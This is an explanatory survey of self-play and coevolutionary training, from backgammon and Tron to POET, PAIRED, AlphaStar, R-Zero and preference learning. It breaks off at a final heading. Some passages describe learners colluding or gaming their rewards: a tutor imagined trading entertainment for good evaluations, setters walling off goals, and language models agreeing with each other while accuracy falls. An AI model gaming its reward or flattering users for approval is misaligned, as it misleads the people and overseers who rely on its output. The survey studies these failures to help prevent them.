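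After 100,000 generations, the network won 40 per cent of its games against PUBEVAL. Tests against its ancestors from generations 1,000 and 10,000 showed fairly steady progress, with no large cycles. When Pollack and Blair repeated the experiment ten times with the same schedule for tightening the rules, only one network became competitive, apparently because the rules had tightened before the others were ready. They then tightened the rules only when challengers were succeeding more than 15 per cent of the time, and all ten networks became competitive.

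To test whether it mattered that the opponent was also learning, Pollack and Blair also trained networks against fixed opponents taken from different stages of the original run. Networks facing a weak opponent improved quickly at first and then slowed, while those facing a strong one improved very slowly at first. Averaged over four runs, self-play, in which the champion itself served as the opponent, did better than training against any of the fixed opponents. It kept the chance of winning near 50 per cent, where games are most informative.

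### Why backgammon may resist collusion

Backgammon has no draws, which rules out the simplest form of collusion. The dice also keep producing positions that neither player chose, and almost any position can eventually lead to almost any other, so no single move can confine the game to one style the way an early exchange of queens might in chess. Players can also learn skills such as blocking and racing independently of each other, so progress does not depend on discovering skills in a fixed order.

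Giving away easy wins is difficult because a few dice rolls can reverse a game. Pollack and Blair measured this by taking 100 positions at each stage of the game and playing each one out with 200 different dice sequences. As long as opposing pieces could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15 and 85 per cent. Nearly every move could therefore affect the result, and the network could learn from it. They thought randomness alone would not be enough, because Monopoly has dice too, but an early lead in property tends to grow.

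Blair and Pollack see a similar resistance in Karl Sims's simulated creatures, which evolved to compete for a cube. A pair of creatures might in theory collude by keeping the cube on the left side of the arena. But the arena is continuous, so a creature that is good on the left can gradually extend its skill to the centre and then to the right, with no natural barrier to stop its learning.

Pollack and Blair also suggest that cycling, in which a small group of champions beat one another in a circle, may sometimes help. It could block progress, but its instability might also prevent any mediocre group from remaining dominant.

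Blair and Pollack acknowledge that all of this is conjecture. They did not run the same hill-climber on a game that makes collusion easy, or remove the dice from backgammon to see whether collusion appeared. Their results show that a very simple learner could make progress at backgammon through self-play, but not which features of the game made that possible.

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, disputed their claim to have roughly matched his 1992 results. His network with the same number of hidden units won nearly 56 per cent of its games against PUBEVAL, while theirs typically won about 40 per cent and once reached 45. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 points in the rating system used in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When Tesauro repeated their experiment, his best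 network won 41 per cent. Its weights were still very small when it stopped improving, so it could do little more than add up separate features of a position, without learning how they interact.

Tesauro concluded that strong claims about why TD-Gammon worked were unwarranted. His results weaken the claim that the learning method was not essential more than they weaken the claim that backgammon resists collusion. They also suggest that the hill-climber's plateau was not a collusive equilibrium, because a network of nearly the same design got well past it through self-play in the same game with a better learning method.

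## Tron on the internet: programs that evolved against people

Self-play was less successful in Tron, a game from the 1982 Disney film of that name. Two players steer motorcycles that move at constant speed, turn only at right angles and leave solid walls behind them. The first to hit a wall loses. When researchers at Brandeis University evolved programs by having them play each other, many runs ended with both programs moving in tight spirals, as far apart as possible, and neither learning to attack. The researchers called this "live and let live". *The Internet as a Virtual Ecology* (Funes, Sklar and colleagues, 1997) proposed using visitors to a website as opponents instead.

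### Breeding in the background, testing on people

Visitors played in their browsers against a different program each game. The programs could sense the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions but not the opponent's position, while a person saw the whole arena.

People supplied only a few hundred games a day. Most random variants of a program are bad, so testing all of them on people would have wasted these games and bored the visitors. The researchers therefore ran two populations:

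1. A foreground population of 100 programs played the visitors. A generation lasted until every newcomer had played at least ten games and every survivor from earlier generations at least five.
2. The server then ranked the 100 programs and discarded the worst ten.
3. Meanwhile, a background population of 1,000 programs played against 25 training opponents, 15 of them the programs with the best results against people. The ten best programs from the background took the vacant places.

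Newcomers played about 18 per cent of the games under this scheme.

A plain count of wins would have favoured programs that happened to meet beginners. The researchers instead compared a program's results against each visitor with how all the programs did against that visitor:

$$F(a) = \sum_{h} \left( \frac{l(h,a)}{p(h,a)} - \frac{l(h)}{p(h)} \right)\left(1 - e^{-p(h)/10}\right)$$

The sum runs over every visitor $h$ who has played program $a$. $p(h,a)$ is the number of games between them and $l(h,a)$ is the number the visitor lost, while $p(h)$ and $l(h)$ are the visitor's totals against all programs. If a visitor has lost 60 of 100 games, including three of four against program $a$, that visitor adds 0.75 − 0.60, or 0.15 points, to the program's score. The last factor gives less weight to visitors who have played few games. It is almost 1 for someone with 100 games and about 0.18 for someone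 with two.

The researchers also wanted to discourage programs and people from cooperating. If a visitor deliberately lost every game, no program would do better than average against that visitor, so the games would add nothing to any program's score.

### Better programs or weaker visitors?

Over the first 82 days and 37,295 games, the programs' win rate rose from about 28 to 55 per cent. *Co-evolution, Determinism and Robustness* (Blair, Sklar and Funes, 1998) reports that it was above 60 per cent some months later. By then, more than 2,500 people had played an average of 53 games each, and one had played 5,028.

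These figures reflect changes in both the programs and the visitors. A sharp dip in the programs' results around game 8,000 came mostly from a single skilled player. People also learned quickly, losing roughly 70 per cent of their first games but only about half of their tenth. Regular visitors therefore lowered the programs' share of wins, while new ones raised it. A CIAO plot could not separate these effects because it requires games against the old opponents.

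The researchers first looked only at each person's first ten games, assuming that newcomers are about equally good whenever they arrive. The share of these games that the programs won rose from around 40 to nearly 74 per cent. Counting only early games removes most of the effect of practice, but the assumption is questionable. If the first people to find the site were keen players of such games and later ones were not, the programs would win more often even if they stayed the same.

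Funes (2001), in *Evolution of Complexity in Real-World Domains*, replaced the win rate with a rating for every program and every person, using the Bradley–Terry model with players in place of answers. To follow one player over time, Funes held all other ratings fixed and re-estimated that player's rating for each successive stretch of games. For example, a player who wins six out of ten games against opponents rated −1 gets a rating of about −0.6 for that stretch. The same calculation works for a group, so Funes could treat all the programs as one player and all the people as another.

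The programs' combined rating rose from below −2 to around 0. Funes found that the system started out rated below 70 per cent of visitors, ended in the top 5 per cent, and reached the top 3 per cent after further changes. Many of the visitors had played only a few games, which makes this ranking less impressive, but the system also overtook the regulars. Funes reports that the 78 people who played at least 400 games improved on average from −2.4 to −0.8 over those games. A player rated 0 should beat one rated −0.8 about 69 per cent of the time.

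These regulars improved as much in 400 games as the system did in about 100,000. Yet the combined rating of all visitors fluctuated without any trend, because beginners kept arriving. A flat average across users can therefore hide large changes in the individuals who stay, so it does not by itself show that a system has left its users unchanged.

### What the rating can and cannot show

The rating accounts for which opponents a player happened to face, since a win against a veteran counts for more than a win against a beginner. Each program stays exactly as it was when it entered the site, which gives the rating a fixed reference that a comparison between two changing populations would lack. Some programs played hundreds of games over many generations, so they link visitors from different months, though any one person met a given program only a few times.

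But a single number cannot represent a program that beats beginners and loses to experts, or three players where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The basic calculation also gives each person one rating for their whole history, even if they improved greatly. Funes listed improvements the method needed, including error estimates and sensitivity to time.

The ratings also exposed a fault in the original fitness formula, which heavily favored long-lived programs because it added up points over all the visitors a program had met. A program that did 5 percentage points better than average against 300 experienced visitors would collect 15 points. A newcomer that won all its games against ten experienced visitors, who usually lost half the time, would collect only 5. Funes found a group of veteran programs that were somewhat better than average and that newer programs could not dislodge.

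The system stopped improving between roughly game 148,000 and game 220,000, although the background population was by then supplying better newcomers. The cause was a scoring error, not a failure of coevolution, but on a performance graph the plateau looks much like a mediocre stable state. From about game 234,000, Funes selected programs by their ratings, and the system improved again.

*Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) notes that ratings of the kind used in the new method diverge for a player who wins or loses every game. Funes gave undefeated programs a rating of infinity, so they always survived to play more people. This is sensible for selection, because a lucky program will soon lose, but it makes the top ratings at any moment a poor guide to strength.

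### What self-play missed

Funes found that the programs that reached the website ranged from very bad to very good against people, although every one had come out near the top of a population bred in the background. They should all have been about equally good if skill against programs carried over to people.

Funes also bred programs for several hundred generations without any information from people and tested them against 90 programs that had done well on the site. In the best runs, they won about 65 per cent of these games. After about 100 generations, the population kept changing but stopped improving. Funes then picked ten programs, each the best of its generation, and put them on the website.

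Of the ten programs, the one that won only 10 per cent of its games against the 90 test programs also did terribly against people, with a rating below 99.9 per cent of all programs. Among the other nine, success against the test programs, which had themselves beaten people, was almost unrelated to success against people. Funes reports that a program that won 47 per cent of its test games ranked above 81 per cent of all programs in play against people, while one that won 97 per cent ranked above 77 per cent, and one that won 76 per cent ranked above only 41 per cent.

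Funes concluded that self-play alone could not have brought the system to expert level, and the evidence is reasonably good but not decisive. Eight of the ten programs ranked above more than half of all the programs that had faced people, so self-play did produce competent players. Ten is also a small sample, and Funes chose the programs for their varied test scores, not because they were the best that self-play could produce. It is safer to conclude that self-play produced some good players but could not identify them.

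Blair and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They applied the backgammon hill-climber to Tron and trained three neural networks purely by self-play. One improved over 40,000 generations until it won about 70 per cent of its games against five of the best programs from the website, and one version of it beat all five. An earlier attempt at hill-climbing in Tron, described in *Hill Climbing*, had failed because beating a close relative did not show how a player would do against a very different strategy.

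Tron has no dice, so two fixed programs play the same game every time they meet. The network's success therefore counts against the idea that self-play needs randomness to avoid collusion. It is weaker evidence about whether people were necessary, because Blair and colleagues did not test the network on people, and Funes's ten programs show how little can be inferred from results against other programs. Another network that Blair and colleagues trained used a single defensive spiral against every opponent, and it consistently beat two of the five programs and nearly always lost to the other three.

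### Tutors that learn from their pupils

Visitors to the Tron site wanted to win, and a public ranking added a point for each win and subtracted one for each loss. Pupils have more mixed motives. When Sklar and colleagues proposed software tutors that would evolve by interacting with pupils, they feared a "silent pact" in which the tutor avoids difficult topics and entertains the pupil in exchange for a good evaluation. Tutor and pupil might also keep returning to the pupil's favourite material.

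The difficulty is that every obvious way of rewarding the tutor has its own bad outcome:

| The tutor's reward depends on | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Covering the whole subject | The pupil sees everything and absorbs little |
| Questions the pupil gets right | The tutor sticks to familiar material |
| Questions the pupil gets wrong | The questions are far too hard |
| The pupil's attention or approval | The tutor becomes an entertainer |

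Sklar and colleagues thought designers would have to balance these rewards and adjust them as the pupil learned, but they gave no formula. They hoped that letting pupils explore a subject in any order would help, as the many separate skills in backgammon had seemed to help.

A later system, the Community of Evolving Learners, put some of this into practice. In *Toward a Community of Evolving Learners*, Sklar and Pollack planned a website where children would play short educational games against each other or against software, with tasks just within or just beyond their reach. Sklar tried it in 1999 with 44 children aged about nine to eleven at a primary school (*CEL*, 2000). In two of the games, the children raced to type ten words that an evolutionary algorithm chose from a dictionary of about 35,000. If a child typed a word more slowly than their own average, the algorithm replaced it with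 a similar word for more practice. If they typed it faster, the algorithm took the next word from a distant part of the dictionary.

The four children whose results Sklar plotted had all seen words from a large part of the range of difficulty, though the slowest typist's words were more concentrated. Sklar contrasted this with a hypothetical course in which children must finish each level before starting the next. The trial mainly checked that the system worked in a school, and it could not test the fear of a silent pact. Children rated how much they enjoyed each game, but the algorithm used only their typing speed, so they could not reward it for being entertaining.

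### Picbreeder: selection by liking

Picbreeder, a website that Jimmy Secretan, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues opened in 2007, bred images solely according to which ones users liked. Users did not have to win anything or say what they were looking for. The site showed a page of small images, each drawn by a small neural network that computed each point's shade from its position. The user clicked on one or more favourites, and the site filled the next page with mutated or recombined versions of them.

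User fatigue usually limits this kind of breeding. Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 survey of interactive evolution put a typical session at ten or twenty generations, too few to get far from random blobs. The Tron site avoided the problem by using the results of games that people played for fun. Picbreeder let users publish an image and let anyone else continue from it, so a lineage could grow for much longer than any one person was willing to work on it. Some lineages led to recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars.

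Users also changed their minds as they went. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Joel Lehman describe how Stanley started from another user's picture of an alien face, noticed that the eyes were beginning to resemble wheels, and ended up with a car. This was coevolution on a small scale, within a single session, because the images changed what Stanley was looking for and Stanley's new choices then changed the images. Stanley judged that it went well, and there was no external standard, such as a requirement to produce an alien, by which it could have gone badly.

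Brian Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, set pictures from the site as fixed targets and had a similar algorithm try to breed them automatically. It usually failed on the more complex ones. Stanley and Lehman take this as evidence that the stepping stones to an interesting result rarely resemble it, so rewarding resemblance misdirects the search. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the automatic search, because users had found the target pictures without aiming for them, and a user told to produce a particular skull from scratch might have failed too.

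## Open-ended learning: systems that set their own challenges

Picbreeder had no target, but people still chose every picture. Researchers in open-ended learning want to automate that choice too, using programs that keep inventing challenges and learning from them with no fixed end point. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) ask whether such a process could, in principle, forever produce and solve increasingly diverse and complex challenges, though the only success they can cite is natural evolution.

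A system can produce new things without getting better at anything. In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) followed a population of simulated cells through 101 runs of three hours each. The cells formed ten distinct kinds of body, but novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely related and sometimes diverged. Moreno and colleagues picked this population out of 40 for its unusual shape, so the study doesn't show how often such divergence happens.

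A program that sets its own challenges must also avoid making them trivial or impossible. If every simulated walker crosses a flat field, or every one falls into the same canyon, their scores don't distinguish the better walkers from the worse. This is a form of disengagement in which a landscape replaces one of the populations. Wang and colleagues add that the search can stagnate when the challenges stop becoming more complex, or when the solutions get stuck at a poor level on solvable challenges.

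### POET: courses and walkers

An earlier system, minimal criterion coevolution, used mazes as its challenges and excluded impossible ones with a simple rule. A maze could reproduce if at least one solver got through it, and a solver could reproduce if it got through at least one maze. The mazes grew more complex, but a solver gained nothing by solving a maze well. The rule also excluded any maze that was slightly too hard for the current solvers, even if one of them could have learned to solve it with a little practice.

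POET's challenges are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. For each course, it trains a separate neural network to control a two-legged walker.

1. Each walker trains on its own course.
2. The algorithm makes altered copies of courses whose walkers are doing well, for example with wider gaps.
3. It tries existing walkers on the new courses and discards those where the scores are too low or too high. Nobody has to have solved a course for it to survive.
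4. From time to time, it tries walkers on one another's courses. A visitor that does better than the resident walker replaces it.

The last step, called transfer, was essential. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees, which worked well enough that it never learned to stand up. A descendant on a course with stumps had to stand, and it beat the shuffler when the algorithm moved it back to flat ground.

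Wang and colleagues report that POET solved courses that neither direct training nor a step-by-step curriculum leading to the same course could solve. This comparison favoured POET because the target courses were ones it had already generated and solved. The comparison with Picbreeder's pictures has the same weakness.

Researchers also had to set POET's limits on difficulty by hand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues object to this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), and also to the computation POET uses on courses it then discards. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up to POET, acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

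### PAIRED: paying the setter for regret

Dennis and colleagues wanted the difficulty to adjust itself. Random mazes rarely contain interesting walls. A setter that earns reward whenever the learner fails (a "minimax" setter) has an incentive to wall off the goal. Their algorithm, PAIRED, therefore uses two learners, a protagonist and an antagonist, and pays the setter for the gap between their scores:

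$$\text{Regret}(\theta) = U_\theta(\pi^A) - U_\theta(\pi^P)$$

Here $\theta$ is the layout of the maze, $U_\theta$ is the total reward an agent earns in it, and $\pi^A$ and $\pi^P$ are the policies of the antagonist and the protagonist. The setter and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. With made-up scores between 0 and 1, three mazes might compare as follows:

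| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret | Minimax setter's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax setter scores highest by walling off the goal. A setter rewarded for regret, the gap between the antagonist's and the protagonist's results, scores nothing for that maze because the antagonist can't solve it either. It scores only on solvable mazes, and once the protagonist has learned one, the regret disappears and the setter has to find another. Ficici and Pollack's friendly and hostile predictors worked on much the same principle 22 years earlier.

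PAIRED's agents did better on unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with random or minimax setters. Dennis and colleagues also prove that, if rewards clearly separate success from failure and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, a policy that minimises worst-case regret will do so too. The proof applies to the ideal solution, which training may never reach.

In practice, the antagonist is only another learner. A solvable maze that defeats both agents earns the setter zero, just like an impossible one, so the setter gains no reward by exposing a weakness the agents share. Luck can also inflate the regret estimate. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. Suppose success in a maze is a coin toss and each agent gets four attempts. The protagonist averages 0.5, while at least one of the antagonist's attempts succeeds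 15 times out of 16, so the expected regret is about 0.44 even though there is nothing to learn.

### AlphaStar's league and the spinning top

POET and PAIRED deal mainly with difficulty, while AlphaStar's league was a response to forgetting and cycling. AlphaStar, described in 2019 by Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind, learned StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies while seeing only part of the map. An early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy, a solid defence can beat the early attack, and the investor can outgrow the defender. A program that only plays its current self can cycle through these strategies indefinitely, and may forget how to beat those it no longer faces.

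The DeepMind team therefore trained several kinds of player together:

- Main agents played their current selves in about a third of their games. Most of the other games were against past players from the whole league, especially those they tended to lose to.
- Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. They did not have to be good against anyone else.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

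Keeping old players as opponents is known as a hall of fame. The exploiters were a further safeguard, since a hall of fame only tests for weaknesses that some earlier player could exploit. The league also had to prevent disengagement, in which matches become too one-sided to learn from. When a main exploiter was winning less than a fifth of its games against a main agent, it practised against earlier versions of that agent instead. It played each version with a frequency proportional to $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the exploiter's chance of winning, so it played evenly matched versions most often.

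AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. Its agents started by imitating human games, and a penalty kept them from moving too far from that starting point. The human games therefore served as reference data, so the system was not a closed loop.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues proposed an explanation of when such variety is needed. They pictured a game as a spinning top whose height is skill and whose width is the room for cycles among styles of play. There are few ways to lose every game or to play almost perfectly, but many middling styles, each of which beats some of the others, so the shape is widest in the middle. A population at middling skill needs enough variety to cover the cycle, because a newcomer that beats every style at one level must be more skilled. Near the highest skill level, a few opponents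 may be enough.

The researchers found this shape in strategies sampled from games including tic-tac-toe, Go and StarCraft. But the tip may be wider than it looks. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that nearly always beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by creating positions in which KataGo blundered. Human amateurs could beat the new program, and KataGo normally beats any human, so the three formed a cycle that included a superhuman player.

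Later work has kept the idea of a persistent opponent. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, score each candidate against a long-lived reference opponent as well as current ones. This brought their populations closer to equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, whereas plain evolution moved away from it. In two games that reward coordination, plain evolution did about as well. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, list AlphaStar among the systems in which researchers have seen cycling or instability. They prove that a coevolving population can reliably keep an equilibrium it has found only if mutation is weak enough, and they show how to calculate the threshold from the selection rule.

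### Core War: old opponents for programs written by a language model

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of old opponents in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. The language model GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the programs, and the search kept the best program of each behavioural type.

The researchers first evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. For 283 of these, at least one evolved program could win or tie. But on average, an evolved program won or tied against only 27.9 per cent of the human-written programs, so most evolved programs were specialists.

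They then ran successions of champions from 96 different starting programs. When each newcomer faced up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest, the number of three-way cycles fell by 77 per cent. A cycle requires some champion to lose to an earlier one, which this training discourages. Success against 317 human-written programs, used as an external standard, also rose over the rounds, even when each newcomer faced only its immediate predecessor. Those lineages therefore cycled and improved at the same time, as Funes and Pujals's analysis allows.

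Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. Within each run, behaviour changed less and less. Part of that slowdown comes from the design, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents. Nolfi and Floreano had raised the same objection to the hall of fame.

### R-Zero: a model that writes its own exam

Core War has rules that decide who wins. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without even such rules in *R-Zero*. They made two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes maths problems and a Solver that answers them, and gave them no questions or answers from outside.

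1. The Challenger writes problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct.
2. If a share $p$ of the answers match the most common one, the Challenger earns $1 - 2|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. This is 1 when half of them match, 0.4 when eight in ten do, and 0 when all do. The Challenger loses reward for problems that resemble others in the same batch.
3. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 problems. The program keeps those where between three and seven of the ten answers match.
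4. The Solver trains on these problems, earning 1 for each answer that matches the most common one and 0 for any other.

The Solver therefore earns its reward for agreeing with itself, and no step checks whether the common answer is right.

The preference for even splits makes sense given the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It takes several answers to the same question and converts each answer's reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

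$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \varepsilon}$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four answers are right, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of about +1 and the wrong ones about −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Only the penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model then affects training.

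R-Zero's Solver trains on five answers per question. If each is right with the same independent probability $p$, the chance that a question gives no signal is $p^5 + (1-p)^5$:

| Chance that an answer is right | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% or 20% | 33% |
| 90% or 10% | 59% |
| 99% or 1% | 95% |

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for aiming at 50 per cent. A measure of the distance between the current Solver and an ideal one has a lower bound proportional to $p(1-p)$, the same expression that AlphaStar's exploiters used. But the bound is zero for a problem the Solver always gets wrong, even though the Solver may have a lot to learn from it. The argument therefore supports 50 per cent as a sensible target but doesn't prove that it is the best one.

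With graded scores, the problem is that the formula can amplify noise. Suppose a judge gives four answers 0.901, 0.900, 0.900 and 0.899. The formula turns these into advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, just as it would for 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If the small differences are noise, the Solver trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences in quality. Graded scores therefore help only if the judge can reliably tell better answers from worse ones.

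### How the improvement ended

R-Zero at first raised the average score of a model with four billion parameters on seven maths benchmarks, from 42.6 to 49.1 over three iterations. But *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) ran the same method for five iterations and the score ended at 42.9, almost back to where it was before training. A model twice the size lost less, falling from 54.7 after three iterations to 53.1 after five. Huang and colleagues likewise found that larger models took longer to decline, but every size they tested in this way eventually did.

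One possible cause is wrong answers in the training data. Taking GPT-4o's answers as correct, Huang and colleagues found that the Solver's most common answer was right on 79 per cent of the problems in the first iteration and 63 per cent in the third. The Challenger's problems were getting harder, as intended, which made the Solver's vote less reliable. With Gemini as the reference, accuracy fell from 71 to 42 per cent over four iterations. The loop had no internal measure of this decline, because the share of matching answers can stay near one half whether or not the most common answer is correct. Both models could score well while quality by an external standard fell. This resembles collusion, although this system kept declining instead of settling.

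Wrong answers don't fully explain the decline in performance. The smallest model began to get worse when 71 per cent of its most common answers were still right, while the four-billion-parameter model kept improving until that figure fell to 49 per cent. Li and colleagues blame repetition. R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch, but the Challenger can reuse a problem from an earlier iteration, or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. GPT-4o classified 71 per cent of new problems as repeats of earlier ones at first, and 84 per cent later.

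Li and colleagues call this cycling. But a rising share of repeats could equally mean that the Challenger narrowed to a few kinds of problem and stayed there, which would be lock-in. The low variety of its outputs fits lock-in at least as well as cycling.

Their remedy, R-Diverse, gives the Challenger a memory. It translates each problem into a short program that solves it, and penalises new problems whose programs resemble stored ones. The Solver keeps practising on old problems, which make up 30 per cent of its training set. With R-Diverse, the smaller model improved through all five iterations and reached 52.6, compared with 49.6 without the memory. Unlike a hall of fame, which brings back old opponents, this memory mostly keeps the Challenger away from old problems, and the method relies on the Solver's practice to prevent forgetting.

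### Which safeguards need an outside checker

Some systems check their work using something that does not learn. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both writes and solves coding tasks, and running the code shows whether an answer is right. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a question writer and a solver that rely on an external search environment. The writer earns less reward for easy questions as the solver improves, much as in R-Zero.

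A model that sets problems for another model can narrow the range of problems it sets, even when a checker stops wrong answers from counting as right. A Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Report*, trained one model to write number puzzles for another, with a fixed rule checking every answer. The puzzle writer collapsed onto a single hard difficulty, and the solver averaged 40.5 per cent, against 59.0 per cent for the version without a learned puzzle writer. This is one small experiment, but wrong answers counted as right can't have caused the collapse.

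The safeguards therefore depend on different things, and some survive better than others when the judge is a person's taste:

| Safeguard | What it needs | With taste as the judge |
|---|---|---|
| POET's limits on difficulty | A score that keeps its meaning | The same rating may mean something else next year |
| PAIRED's regret | Two agents judged by the same rule | A gap may reflect the judge's mood |
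| Old opponents | Stored opponents and a rule for who wins | A company can store old answers, but not old tastes |
| Problems near 50 per cent | Answers that differ in score | The filter may select questions that divide people |
| Memory of past problems | A measure of similarity | Still works, if similarity is measurable |

The filter for even splits could do some harm here. A split among the Solver's answers to a maths problem usually means that it is close to learning the method, but a split in approval on a question about politics or humour may only mean that half the raters like something the other half dislikes. A setter rewarded for such splits would learn to look for contentious questions, and more training would not resolve the disagreement. The spinning top is also less reassuring, because it narrows only where there is something like perfect play, and if there is no best condolence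 letter, the cycles may never get smaller.

### A judge that learns too

Huang and colleagues considered subjective tasks such as creative writing out of R-Zero's reach. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) attempted them in *J-Zero* by adding a Judge, a Bradley–Terry reward model. Their Challenger gets a higher reward when the Judge gives the Solver's answers low scores. This is the minimax incentive that leads to walled-off goals, so the researchers train the Solver only on the questions where its answers receive the most varied scores.

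With a frozen Judge, the Solver improved for about three iterations and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues conclude that it had reached the limit of what the Judge could tell apart. When they retrained the Judge in every iteration, the Solver improved through all ten. Its average on three open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 20.8, against 16.4 with the frozen Judge. They ran R-Zero for comparison, and it peaked after two iterations. That was one iteration earlier than Huang and colleagues had found on a somewhat different set of benchmarks.

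Earlier work showed that training a judge on pairs it labels itself can succeed, but this risks reinforcing the judge's biases. Chu and colleagues instead infer which answer in a pair is better from how the models produced the two answers. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer questions. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

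They checked these assumptions with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first kind of pair, it preferred the Solver's answer 88 per cent of the time at the start and about 66 per cent later. In the second kind, it preferred the assembled answer only 21 per cent of the time in the first iteration and less than half the time until the fourth, after which the figure rose to between 70 and 80 per cent. Only this outside check revealed that, by Claude's judgement, most labels of the second kind were wrong for the first three iterations.

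Human preferences entered this system mainly through the Judge, which started as a reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data. No one's preferences changed during the experiment, so it tests a loop between models and cannot show what happens when people adapt. The benchmarks also use language models to grade the answers, so it is unclear how far the gains reflect what people would like.

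Inferring which item in each pair is better means guessing at people's taste. Breaking a proof into steps probably improves it, and someone can check the proof. A condolence letter assembled from parts might be more complete but worse, and only its readers could tell. If they had already read hundreds of such letters, their idea of a good one might have changed too.

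## Training on pairwise preferences that run in a circle

Taste can make training go wrong even if it never changes. Suppose a company's raters fall into three equal groups, which rank three styles of answer differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concise | Warm | Thorough |
| 2 | Warm | Thorough | Concise |
| 3 | Thorough | Concise | Warm |

A majority's preferences can be circular even when every rater's are consistent. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three styles of answer from best to worst. Group 1 ranks them concise, warm, thorough; group 2 ranks them warm, thorough, concise; and group 3 ranks them thorough, concise, warm. Two-thirds of raters then prefer concise answers to warm ones, two-thirds prefer warm to thorough, and two-thirds prefer thorough to concise. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and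 *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses it to compare ways of training a model.

No Bradley–Terry scores can fit these majorities. A two-to-one majority corresponds to a score difference of about 0.69, so concise would have to score 0.69 above warm, warm 0.69 above thorough, and thorough 0.69 above concise. Together, these differences would require concise to score about 2.08 above itself.

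If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every style the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If they never compare thorough with concise, the scores fit the data perfectly but predict that concise would win 80 per cent of those comparisons, when it would lose two-thirds of them. Leaving out a different pair would give a different style the highest score. The trained policy therefore depends on which comparisons the company collected.

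### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a method that does without scores, called Nash learning from human feedback. It uses a preference model, which takes a question and two answers and predicts the chance that people prefer the first. Training then becomes a game between two policies. Each writes an answer, and its payoff is the chance that a rater prefers that answer to the other one. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time:

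$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a rater prefers an answer from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. In the example, the equilibrium policy writes in each style a third of the time, and every style wins half its comparisons against this mix.

If group 1 makes up 40 per cent of raters and the others 30 per cent each, the equilibrium is 40 per cent concise, 20 per cent warm and 40 per cent thorough. Although 70 per cent of raters prefer warm to thorough, thorough gets twice the share of warm because it is the only style that beats concise.

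An equilibrium's guarantee covers only pairwise comparisons and doesn't ensure that users are satisfied. With equal groups, the mix gives each user their favourite style a third of the time, while always writing concisely would give a third of users their favourite every time. The circle exists only because the company pools the groups' preferences. A model that could tell which group a user belonged to could give everyone their first choice.

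Pásztor and colleagues propose something in between, where one policy writes an answer and a second reads it and writes one that most people would prefer. If the first answer is concise, the next is thorough, and the one after that is warm. A user who keeps asking sees their favourite within three answers, while three independent draws from the equilibrium mix include it only 70 per cent of the time. The cycle is useful here because the user can stop at any point.

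### Why self-play goes round

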